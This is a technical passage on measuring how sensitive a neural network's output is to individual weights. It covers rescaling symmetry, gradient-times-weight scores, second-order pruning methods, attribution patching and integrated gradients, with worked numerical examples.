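| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 1, 0.1 | 0.1175, 1.175 | 0.1175 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.235, 2.35 | 0.1175 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | −1 | −0.1175 | 0.1175 |
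| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | 1 | −0.235 | −0.235 |

Before the rescaling, the weight from the first hidden unit to A was twice as sensitive as the weight from input 2 into that unit. Afterwards it is one-fiftieth as sensitive, although the network gives the same answer as before to every input.

In general, multiplying a weight by λ in this way divides its derivative by λ. Because λ is positive, the derivative keeps its sign, and a derivative of zero stays zero. Some weights also keep their order relative to each other. The weights from the inputs into one first-layer unit share the same factor, so their order is fixed, and so is the order of the weights from one hidden unit to the different classes. In a convolutional network, the factors apply to whole channels, so the weights that a filter applies to the same input channel keep their order too. Most other pairs of weights with nonzero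 derivatives can swap places in the ranking.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the symmetry to show that one can make the loss around a ReLU network's weights as sharp as one likes without changing the network's behaviour. They used this result to argue against a popular explanation that networks work on new data because training finds places where the loss is flat. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) states more generally that derivatives with respect to the parameters "can be changed arbitrarily" while the function stays the same.

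### How far apart the scales get in training

People don't normally multiply some of a network's weights by 10 after training, so the practical risk depends on how training affects the scales. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) studied an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They found that, for each hidden ReLU unit, this kind of training never changes the sum of the squared incoming weights and squared bias minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights.

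For the first hidden unit of the worked example, this quantity is 1.25 − 1.25 = 0. After the rescaling it is 0.0125 − 125, or about −125. Idealised training that passes through the first version therefore cannot reach the second. If a network's incoming and outgoing weights start with similar overall size, they stay balanced in this sense. Extreme rescalings are therefore unlikely to appear by themselves.

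Kunin and colleagues show that the finite steps used in real training break the conservation law. Weight decay also breaks it, but this helps because it shrinks the difference between the two sums. The balance still depends on the starting values and the training method rather than on the function the network has learned. Two laboratories could therefore train networks that compute the same function but have different weight scales, and get different sensitivity rankings.

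The scales can also change after training. Engineers often speed up a finished network by merging each batch normalisation layer, which standardises the outputs of the layer before it, into that earlier layer's weights. This multiplies each filter's weights by a different number and divides their derivatives by that number, without changing the network's outputs.

### Gradient times weight

Gradient times weight avoids the problem, because rescaling multiplies the weight by λ and divides its derivative by λ. In the table, the product is 0.470 in both versions for the weight from the first hidden unit to A, and 0.1175 in both for the weight from input 2 into that unit.

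The product measures how sensitive the confidence is to a percentage change in a weight. Raising a weight by 1% changes the confidence by about 0.01 times the product. For the weight from the first hidden unit to A, this predicts an increase of 0.0047, which matches the actual increase whether the weight goes from 1 to 1.01 or from 10 to 10.1.

The same fact has a neat form in logarithms. Write the size of the weight as |w| = exp(u), so that u is the logarithm of its size. When u changes, w changes at the rate w, and the chain rule gives

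∂p/∂u = w · ∂p/∂w.

Gradient times weight is the derivative with respect to u, the logarithm of the weight's size. Rescaling the weight by λ adds the constant log λ to u, which doesn't change the derivative.

As in the toy classifier, the negative of the product gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weight. For the weight from the first hidden unit to A, the estimated fall in confidence is 0.470 and the actual fall is 0.440. For the weight from input 2 into that unit, the estimate is 0.1175 and the actual fall is 0.122. Removing a weight has the same effect in both versions of the network, since zero times any factor is zero. Yet the raw sensitivities of the rescaled network rank the second weight far above the first, even though removing it lowers the confidence only about a quarter as much.

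The pruning method SNIP ranks weights by the absolute value of each weight times its gradient. *SInGE* (2022) includes the size of the weights when ranking whole neurons because a neuron with a small gradient can still contribute strongly if its weights are large. The paper's score multiplies the length of a neuron's weight vector by the length of its gradient vector. This score stays the same if only that neuron is rescaled, but it changes if the neurons that feed it are rescaled, because different entries of the two vectors then change by different factors. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient before combining the products keeps the score independent of scale.

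Scores based on second derivatives can be made independent of the weights' scale in a similar way. The score in *Optimal Brain Damage* is half the second derivative of the loss times the square of the weight. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, prove that rescaling leaves this score unchanged, because the second derivative shrinks by λ² while the squared weight grows by λ². But they also show that a computational shortcut can make the score depend on scale again. To avoid computing every second derivative, they estimated the ones they needed from a single random vector of 1s and −1s. This estimate includes stray terms from pairs of weights, which depend on the scales of both. The estimated score was not invariant to rescaling in any of their experiments.

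Gradient times weight always gives a score of zero to a weight of exactly zero. That is correct for removal, since removing the weight would do nothing. But the score could hide a weight that would be useful to edit, because it reflects the effect of a percentage change, which leaves a zero weight at zero. Adding a fixed amount to the weight could still change the prediction.

### Products that add up to the logit

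In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times weight divides up a logit exactly. To see why, multiply every weight in one layer by a positive number t. All the weighted sums in that layer grow by the factor t. The ReLUs pass the factor on, and so do all the later layers, so a logit z becomes tz. Now differentiate with respect to t at t = 1. The logit changes at the rate z. Each weight tw changes at the rate w, so the chain rule gives the same rate as a sum over the layer's weights:

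Σ w · ∂z/∂w = z.

The products for a margin add up to the margin in the same way. In the worked example, the margin of A over B is 0.5. The products are 2, 0.5, −1 and −1 for the four weights into the logits, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for the four weights into the hidden units. Both sets add up to 0.5.

The products for the confidence also have equal totals in the two layers, but each total is 0.1175, while the confidence itself is 0.622. With two classes, the total is p_A · p_B times the margin, and it can't exceed about 0.224 however confident the network is. Dividing a prediction into parts therefore requires the margin or a logit. The margin has the advantage that shifts shared by all the logits cancel.

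*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves a more detailed version. For each hidden unit, the products for its incoming weights and bias have the same sum as the products for its outgoing weights. In the example, the first hidden unit has margin products of 0.5 and 0.5 going in, and 2 and −1 going out, so both sums are 1. Kunin and colleagues derive the same rule from rescaling symmetry. If rescaling a unit changes nothing, the effect of increasing its incoming weights by 1% must exactly offset the effect of reducing its outgoing weights by 1%.

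Because the products in each layer add up to the same total, the average product is smaller in layers with more weights. Leaving aside its biases, the Stanford network has 307,200 weights in its first layer and 1,000 in its second, so the average product in the first layer is about 1/307 of the average in the second. Low scores are therefore concentrated in the largest layers. When Tanaka and colleagues pruned an untrained VGG-19 network with SNIP and a related gradient-based method, the largest layers lost their weights fastest. At high pruning levels, a layer lost all its weights, so the network could no longer pass any information from input to output.

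The low scores are valid as estimates for single weights, since each weight in a large layer may do little by itself, but they are a poor guide to removing thousands of weights at once. Tanaka and colleagues recommend using only positive scores and recomputing them after each small round of pruning. As a layer shrinks, its total score is divided among fewer weights, so the remaining weights rise in the ranking.

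### Biases, normalisation and attention

With biases, the products for a layer's weights may no longer add up to the margin, because biases add to the signal partway through the network. If the first hidden unit in the example had a bias of 1, the margin would be 1. The products for the second layer's weights would add up to 1, but those for the first layer's weights would add up to only 0.5. The missing 0.5 is the bias times its derivative. In general, the margin equals the sum of the products for a layer's weights and for the biases in that layer and all later ones.

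*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives the matching result for inputs. A ReLU network's output equals the sum of each input times its gradient, plus a term for each bias if the network has biases. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applied this to the "gazelle" score in the image classifier VGG-16 and calculated, layer by layer, how much came from activations and how much from biases.

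Batch normalisation has a stronger effect. During training, it takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts the average over the current batch of inputs, and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the unit's incoming weights then doesn't change the result, because the average and standard deviation double too. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) notes that the overall size of such weights matters only because it changes the effective learning rate. Because this rescaling has no effect on the result, the products for the unit's incoming weights must add up to zero, as Tanaka and colleagues point out. If a unit has two incoming weights and no bias, and one product is 0.3, the other must be −0.3, no matter how useful the unit is.

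A finished network normally uses fixed averages and standard deviations saved from training. The layer then acts like an ordinary multiplication plus a bias, and the zero-sum rule no longer holds. The same weights on the same image can therefore get different scores in training mode and evaluation mode. Evaluation mode is the natural choice for explaining a finished network's prediction because the network made the prediction in that mode.

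Batch normalisation doesn't remove rescaling symmetry. It usually ends by multiplying each channel by a learned scale and adding a learned bias. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) rescales ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, by multiplying a channel's scale and bias by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by the same factor. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a group of layers, so the weights in those layers can't account for the part of the logit that bypasses them.

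Transformers, the standard design for language models, use a different normaliser called LayerNorm. Even after training, it standardises the activations separately for each input instead of using fixed averages. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analysed how LayerNorm affects gradient times input, the counterpart of gradient times weight for activations. Summed over the activations, gradient times input before the layer equals ε / (ε + variance) times the sum after it, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the sum before the layer is only about 0.001% of the sum after it.

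Attention causes a milder problem. An attention head averages information from different words, in proportions it calculates from the words themselves. Scaling the activations changes both the information and the proportions, so the output doesn't grow by the same factor. Ali and colleagues found that an extra term appears in the sum whenever the scores behind the proportions are correlated with the activations. They fix this by treating the proportions and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass, which restores the sums for inputs.

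Treating an attention head's mixing proportions as constants in the backward pass has a serious drawback for ranking weights. Every query and key weight gets a score of zero, because these weights affect the output only through the proportions. Ordinary gradient times weight does score them, and doubling all the query weights while halving all the key weights changes neither the proportions nor the scores. But the scores for these matrices needn't add up to the logit, so their sizes aren't shares of it.

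### A chain of multiplied weights

One argument against derivative rankings uses the simplest possible network, a single chain in which the output is the product of all the weights:

y = w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ.

When the output y is the product of the weights, the derivative with respect to any weight w is the product of all the others, or y / w. The smallest weight therefore has the largest derivative. With weights of 0.1, 2 and 5, the output is 1 and the derivatives are 10, 0.5 and 0.2. If a weight's contribution should grow with its size, ranking the weights by their derivatives reverses the correct order.

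The calculation is right, but the assumption that a weight's contribution follows its size is hard to defend. If the links pass through ReLU units, rescaling can turn weights of 0.1, 2 and 5 into 5, 2 and 0.1, or into 1, 1 and 1, without changing the output for any input. A measure based on weight size would give a different result for each set, so the proposed replacement fails as well as the raw derivative.

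Gradient times weight gives each of the three links a score of 1, equal to the whole output. These scores correctly reflect what the output depends on, because setting any one of the weights to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. But they can't be shares of a single total, since they add up to three times the output. The same is true of scores across the layers of a full network, because each layer's products add up to the whole logit.

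Equal scores would be wrong for other questions, such as what training changed. Suppose all three weights started at 1. Returning the weight of 5 to its starting value would reduce the output to 0.2, while returning the weight of 0.1 would raise it to 10. Training made one weight amplify the signal and the other weaken it, but gradient times weight gives both the same score because it compares each weight with zero rather than with its starting value.

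A real network contains many chains, and they share weights. A weight's product for a logit is a sum over all the active paths that run through the weight to that logit. Each path contributes its input multiplied by every weight on the path. In the worked example, two paths reach A's logit through the first hidden unit, one from each input, and each contributes 1. The weight from that unit to A is on both paths, so its product for A's logit is 2. The weights from the inputs to that unit are on one path each, so each has a product of 1. Weights on many active paths therefore get high scores, unless positive and negative contributions cancel.

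Gonon and colleagues built a pruning score from these paths. To score a weight, they multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path through it, then add up the products. This equals the weight times the gradient of the same sum taken over all paths in the network, so one backward pass scores every weight. The score uses no images, so it can't explain a particular prediction, but it allowed a direct test of whether independence from scale matters.

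In one experiment, researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and rescaled channels inside its blocks by factors drawn at random from 1, 128 and 4,096. They then removed a share of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training and trained the network again. Removing the smallest 80% of the weights gave an accuracy of 66.5% without rescaling and 15.8% with it. Using the path score to choose which weights to remove gave 66.0% in both cases. When only 20% of the weights were removed, rescaling barely reduced accuracy, even when they were chosen by size. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme factors, so the experiment shows that rescaling can disrupt pruning by size, but not how often it does so in practice. The experiment also didn't test raw sensitivity, which rescaling distorts in the opposite direction from weight size.

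### Parameter-wise functional sensitivity

Muriithi and colleagues deal with scale in another way. They define the pointwise functional sensitivity of a parameter θᵢ as ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ, a list with one derivative for each output of the network f at the input x. Written out, the score they get by squaring these derivatives, averaging them and taking the square root is

Sᵢ = √( average over x of ‖∂f(x)/∂θᵢ‖² / m ),

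where m is the number of outputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. They note that Sᵢ depends on scale like any raw derivative: multiplying a parameter by λ in a rescaling divides its Sᵢ by λ.

They mainly want to know which parameters could produce a chosen change in the function, such as a slight rotation. Usually many combinations of small parameter changes would work, and a standard way to pick one is to minimise the sum of the squared changes. But the result depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose two weights have derivatives of 1 and 3, and the aim is to raise a single output by 1. This method gets 10% of the increase from the first weight and 90% from the second. If a rescaling divides the first weight by 10, its derivative becomes 10, and the shares become 92% and 8%.

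Muriithi and colleagues instead multiply each parameter's change, cᵢ, by its sensitivity, Sᵢ, and minimise the sum of the squares, Σ Sᵢ²cᵢ². Rescaling a parameter multiplies cᵢ and divides Sᵢ by the same factor, so the sum stays the same. With this measure, each weight in the example provides half of the increase both before and after rescaling.

With one output and one input, this normalisation gives every weight with a nonzero derivative an equal share, whatever its value. With many inputs the shares differ, because some weights' effects match the intended change better than others'. The shares still describe which weights could bring about a change, whereas gradient times weight estimates how much each weight contributes to the current output, compared with setting that weight to zero.

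Removing the effect of scale doesn't make a derivative valid over longer distances. Muriithi and colleagues also studied a second kind of network, which had learned the motion of a particle in a rotationally symmetric force field. For the first few steps, following a direction computed once worked much like recomputing it at every step. After that, errors built up, as in their disc-and-ring experiment, even though normalisation had made the direction independent of rescaling.

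## Where a local derivative misjudges a weight

To estimate the effect of removing a weight, gradient times weight assumes that the slope stays constant between the weight's current value and zero. The estimate is exact if that assumption holds, but can be badly wrong otherwise. The cases below come from the worked example with two inputs and two hidden units. In the second row, all four output weights are ten times their original size, and in the last row, the inputs are 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 2.

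| Weight removed | Version of the example | Predicted change in confidence in A | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 to A | Original | −0.470 | −0.440 |
| Hidden unit 1 to A | Output weights times 10 | −0.133 | −0.993 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | Original | +0.235 | +0.109 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | Inputs 2 and 1 | 0 | −0.098 |

### Saturation

Multiplying the output weights by 10 raises the margin of A over B from 0.5 to 5 and the confidence in A from 0.622 to 0.9933. The softmax curve is almost flat there, so the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.235 to 0.0066, and the sensitivity of the confidence to the weight from the first hidden unit to A falls from 0.470 to 0.0133. Since that weight is now 10, the predicted drop in confidence from removing it is 0.133. But removing it lowers A's logit from 25 to 5 while B's stays at 20, so the confidence in A falls to almost zero.

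On a single input, this kind of saturation distorts the size of the estimates but not the order of the weights. Differentiating the margin avoids the problem. The margin's derivative with respect to the same weight is 2, so the predicted fall is 10 × 2 = 20, which matches the actual fall. The logit and the log-odds work equally well here, but the log-probability predicts a fall of 0.13 when the actual fall is about 15, because its derivative contains the factor 1 − p. Someone who needs an answer in terms of probability can estimate the change in each logit and then apply the softmax to the new logits. This takes one backward pass per class.

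None of these choices helps where functions inside the network are nearly flat. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words, and a single query weight accounts for the whole difference of 5 between their scores. The head then gives the first word 0.993 of its attention. The derivative predicts that removing the weight would lower this share by 0.033, but it falls by 0.493, to an even split. The predicted change in the margin between the classes is also wrong, because the backward pass goes through the flat part of the attention softmax.

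Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this failure in language models. They studied activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect from a derivative. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that the estimate missed were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention proportions a lot. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the proportions exactly and using derivatives only for the rest of the network. Correcting the estimates for all the queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. The same idea would work for query and key weights, but it would take much more computation because every weight would need a separate recalculation.

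An inactive ReLU has a derivative of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though resetting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

The last row of the table shows the equivalent case for a weight. With inputs of 2 and 1, the second hidden unit's weighted sum is −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, so the unit is off and both its incoming weights have zero sensitivity. The weight of −1 keeps the unit off. Removing that weight turns the unit on, which pushes the prediction towards B and lowers the confidence in A from 0.777 to 0.679. Any weight that keeps a unit off by holding its weighted sum below zero has zero sensitivity for the same reason.

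### Units that switch partway

A unit can also switch off before a weight reaches zero. In the original example, the second hidden unit's weighted sum is −1 + 2w, where w is the weight from input 2. At w = 1 the sum is 1. As w falls, the unit's output falls, which helps A because the unit favours B. At w = 0.5 the output reaches zero, and lowering w further has no effect.

The derivative at w = 1 only measures how the margin changes near that value. Extrapolating from it predicts that removing the weight would raise the margin by 1, but the margin rises by only 0.5. The confidence rises by 0.109 instead of the predicted 0.235.

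Differentiating the margin therefore doesn't protect against switching, and neither does measuring curvature at the current weights. With all other weights fixed, each logit of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of any one weight, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corners, where it doesn't exist. A weight just short of a corner and a weight far from one can have identical derivatives of every order.

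### A parallel in Bayesian networks

The same problem arises in Bayesian networks, which describe how variables such as diseases and test results depend on each other, using conditional probabilities as parameters. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, examined a network with 932 parameters for staging oesophageal cancer. One parameter, the false-positive rate of a scan for metastases, was set at 0.07. For one patient, the derivative of the probability of stage III with respect to this rate had an absolute value of 0.53, which looks harmless. It would have been 4.74 at a rate of 0.02, and only 0.07 at a rate of 0.20.

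The graph of such a probability against a single parameter is either a straight line or part of a hyperbola, which has a steep arm, a bend and a flat arm. Here the bend was at 0.05, close to the chosen value. The change in probability between two points on a hyperbola equals the difference in the parameter times the geometric mean of the slopes at those points. Lowering the rate from 0.07 to 0.02 therefore changes the probability by about 0.08, while the derivative at 0.07 predicts a change of 0.027. Van der Gaag and Renooij recommend checking parameters near a bend as well as those with large derivatives.

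They also point out that users often care more about which outcome is most likely than about its probability. They therefore propose the admissible deviation, which is how far a parameter can move in each direction before the most likely outcome changes. A parameter with a larger derivative can have a much larger admissible deviation. One parameter with a derivative of 2.07 could rise from 0.02 to 0.17 before the most likely stage changed, while another with a derivative of 1.34 could fall by only 0.002.

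The idea also applies to weights. In the worked example, the weight from the first hidden unit to A can fall by 25% before the network switches to B, both in the original network (from 1 to 0.75) and in the saturated one (from 10 to 7.5), even though their sensitivities differ by a factor of 35. The limit on how far a weight can fall is easy to calculate in the last layer because the logits are linear in the weight. For earlier weights, units may switch on or off before the weight reaches the limit.

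### Interactions between weights

So far only one weight has changed at a time. When several change together, by amounts δ_i, the change in an output f is approximately

Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + Σ_{i<j} h_ij δ_i δ_j.

Here g_i is the derivative with respect to weight i, h_ii is the second derivative, and h_ij is the rate at which g_i changes when weight j changes. Removing weight i means setting δ_i = −w_i. The first sum then adds up the usual gradient-times-weight estimates. The second sum corrects for each weight's curvature, and the third corrects for the interaction between each pair of weights.

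Redundant weights appear only in the third sum. Suppose a main unit outputs w₁ and a backup unit outputs 1 − w₁, so that the backup becomes active only if the main unit fails. The backup reaches the output through the weight w₂, which gives

f = w₁ + w₂(1 − w₁).

With both weights at 1, the output is 1. The derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 1 − w₂ and 1 − w₁, so both are zero. The second derivatives h₁₁ and h₂₂ are zero too. Removing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, so single-weight ablation also gives both a score of zero. Removing both reduces the output to 0. The whole drop comes from the pair term, which is h₁₂ times the two weight changes, or (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1.

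Saturation can make weights look redundant when their contributions simply add up. If two output weights each contribute 5 to the margin, the confidence is 0.99995. Removing either one lowers the confidence only to 0.993, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. The weights are not redundant in their effect on the margin, since each removal lowers it by 5.

A derivative can also underestimate a weight's importance when the weight raises the output directly but lowers it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is w and the indirect effect is −(0.81w + 0.09w²), with w = 1. The output is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and removing the weight reduces it to zero. But the slope of the indirect effect is −0.99, so the total derivative is 0.01, and the estimated drop is a tenth of the true one. The curvature term accounts for the missing 0.09. The slope overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, but because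 the two effects nearly cancel, the estimate of their difference is off by 90%.

Kramár and colleagues identified this as the other main reason attribution patching misses important components. In two of the worst cases they corrected, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect. Their method blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so effects that cancel in the full network still show up in some of the estimates. It needs one backward pass per layer.

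The effects of weights can cancel even without curvature. In the original worked example, the output weights contribute 2, 0.5, −1 and −1 to the margin. Removing the 2 or either −1 alone changes the confidence by at least 0.19, but removing all three together leaves the margin unchanged at 0.5 and the confidence unchanged at 0.622.

### Optimal Brain Damage and its successors

*Optimal Brain Damage* drops the first sum of the expansion, the only one gradient times weight uses, and keeps the second. Le Cun and colleagues wanted to delete the weights that mattered least to the training error. Once training has brought the error to a minimum, the average derivative for every weight is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero for every deletion and curvature is the leading term.

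Optimal Brain Damage leaves out the second derivatives for pairs of different weights because computing them all was impractical. Its digit-recognition network had about 2,600 parameters, so the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, had about 6.5 million entries. The diagonal entries h_ii take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Leaving out the rest means assuming that deleting several weights together increases the error by the sum of what each deletion would add alone.

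The assumption held, and the predicted error matched the actual error, until Le Cun and colleagues had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. After that the two diverged, which they attributed to the missing pair terms and to higher-order terms for larger weights. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance. A weight can also strongly affect the training error without much affecting the class the network chooses. In another network, they used the scores to find a whole layer they could remove. Removing it multiplied the squared error on the training set by 10, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before.

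The argument for dropping the first-order terms doesn't apply when explaining a single prediction. Training minimises the average error, and the margin on one photograph is usually nowhere near a minimum or maximum with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the margin is also linear in each single weight between the points where a ReLU switches on or off, so its second derivative with respect to that weight is zero. A score built like the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*, which uses only these second derivatives, would therefore be zero for every weight.

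Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, attacked the diagonal assumption. Every problem they examined had large off-diagonal terms. They trained a nine-weight network on exclusive-or, where the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one case *Optimal Brain Damage* chose a weight whose deletion left a network that couldn't learn the task even with retraining. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, chose a harmless weight every time. Its score for weight q is

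w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq),

where H is the full Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is the diagonal entry of its inverse for that weight.

Optimal Brain Surgeon scores a weight by how much the error rises when that weight is removed and the others adjust to compensate. Suppose two weights both equal 1, with second derivatives h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 1 and h₁₂ = 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage scores each at 0.5, which is the correct rise in error when one is removed and the other stays fixed. It predicts a rise of 1 for removing both, but the interaction term h₁₂ increases this to 1.9. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores each at 0.095, because adjusting the remaining weight offsets most of the rise in error.

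The lower score is the useful one for making a network smaller, but it is wrong for finding out what an existing prediction relies on, because the network made that prediction without any such adjustment.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extended second-order corrections to language models, again for activations. They found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that caused the error, and using it as the correction made the estimates much worse. The full correction, ½ Σ h_ij δ_i δ_j over the parts of one component's activation, takes one extra backward pass per component.

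Dividing the size of this correction by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score. On one model, flagging estimates with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

The reliability score for the weight from the first hidden unit to A is 0.24 in the original example and 9.9 in the saturated one, so it gives a clear warning where one is needed. Adding the correction works less well. In the original example, it changes the predicted loss of confidence from 0.470 to 0.585, further from the true 0.440. In the saturated example, it predicts a loss of 1.44, which is more than the model's total confidence.

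Zhang and Wang saw similar overshooting. They tested the correction on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. It reduced the average error for GPT-2's five most important components from 18% to 12%, but raised the error for Pythia-410M from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps, with a new correction at each, reduced the error to 3% for GPT-2 and 18% for Pythia-410M. They score components separately, so the corrections leave out interactions between components.

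### Integrated gradients

Another remedy is to average the derivative over the whole journey. Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients for inputs, moving in a straight line from a baseline such as a black image to the actual image. For weights, with baseline values w′, the score is

(w_i − w′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂w_i (w′ + α(w − w′)) dα.

The integral is the average derivative as α goes from 0 to 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes why people hoped this would solve the saturation problem. The plain gradient is taken only at the end of the path, where the output may have flattened, while the integral also includes the parts of the path where the output changes substantially.

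If only one weight moves and its baseline is zero, its integrated-gradients score exactly equals the effect of ablating it, even if parts of the network saturate or switch on or off along the path. But ablation gives the same number with a single forward pass, so there is no reason to integrate. Integrated gradients save computation only if all the weights move together, because each step then gives a derivative for every weight.

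Moving all the weights together, instead of one at a time, changes what an integrated-gradient score measures. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking every weight by the same positive factor α never switches a unit on or off, because it only multiplies each unit's weighted sum by a positive number. With L layers of weights, the margin shrinks by α^L and each derivative by α^(L−1). The average of α^(L−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/L, so the integrated gradient of the margin from a zero baseline is gradient times weight divided by L. It therefore ranks the weights exactly as gradient times weight does, with the same errors where changing a single weight would switch a unit.

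Integrating the gradient of the confidence restores the scores that saturation had shrunk. In the saturated example, the score of the weight from the first hidden unit to A rises from 0.133 to 0.987, close to the 0.993 by which removing that weight lowers the confidence. But the weight from input 2 to the second hidden unit gets −0.493, although removing it could raise the confidence by no more than 0.007. All the scores add up to 0.493, the difference between the network's confidence and the 0.5 of a network whose weights are all zero, but individual scores needn't match the effects of removing each weight separately.

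The choice of baseline changes what a score measures. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, looked for the filters that repair a particular kind of damage in images. They trained a baseline network that only reproduces its input and a target network that repairs the damage, then averaged the loss gradient over 50 mixtures of the two. A filter that does the same job in both networks has nearly the same weights in both, so it gets a low score even if the target network would fail without it. This suits their aim of separating repair from general image reconstruction.

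For a class prediction, another possible baseline is the weights from before training, and the scores would then reflect what training changed. However, the two sets of weights need to correspond. If they come from unrelated training runs, the same unit may have a different function in each, and the difference between its weights would mean little. Even for inputs, where researchers have much more experience, *IG2* (2024) reports no consensus on the best baseline.

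The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to get within 5% for most networks, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 128 for the image classifier AlexNet. Scoring each component along its own path takes far more computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang estimated about 25 days of GPU time per task, even with ten steps.

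More steps don't remove all the noise either. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found that gradients for image inputs are noisier on the flat stretches of the path, and that this noise carries over into ordinary integrated gradients scores.

### An impossibility theorem and its reach

Integrated gradients have a further limit, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem concerns input features. Fix an input, one of its features and a distance δ. Then pick any two ways in which the output might respond as the feature moves within δ of its current value, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the attribution scores has to decide which of the two a model does. For every decision rule,

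specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the chance of deciding correctly when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each taken for the worst model in the class. Random guessing already achieves equality. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete: for every model in the class, the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution.
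- The method is linear: if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The feature can vary over an interval extending beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the part of that interval outside δ.
- The class of models is rich enough to contain every function that shows either behaviour near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

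Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory, are complete and linear. An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another starts at 0, rises at a rate of 2 until x = 0.75, and then falls at a rate of 2. Both models' outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces both methods to give the feature a score of 1 in each model, even though the first model is rising at the input and the second is falling. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes.

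In tests on networks trained on eight standard data sets, SHAP and integrated gradients were nearly always close to random guessing. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover sensitivity scores for weights, because plain derivatives aren't complete. Gradient times weight isn't complete in the required sense either, because its scores don't add up to the logit for every model, though they do within each layer of a ReLU network without biases. Dividing the score by the weight recovers the derivative, so the score contains all the local information that the derivative does.

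Integrated gradients over weights are complete and linear, so whether the theorem applies depends on whether the class of functions is rich enough. For a fixed input and architecture, the output depends on the weights in a restricted way, through products and switches, and can't take an arbitrary shape near the current weights and another one elsewhere. The theorem's conclusion fails for a ReLU network without biases. With a zero baseline, the integrated gradient of the network's margin is the derivative times a known number, so we can always recover the derivative's sign.

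That guarantee no longer holds if the network has biases or the baseline is a trained network. The score then depends on the output at weights far from the current ones, which is also why the scores for inputs fail. A positive integrated gradient therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the weight slightly would raise the confidence.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising because it amounts to the claim that a linear summary can't capture a complicated model. It argues that scores for single features already fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features helps. The main and backup weights are an example of this in networks. The network can do without either weight but not both, which a score for the pair can express and separate scores for each weight cannot.

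Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly, many times if necessary. For weights, that means changing them by the amount in question and rerunning the network.

### Gradient size as a sign of trust

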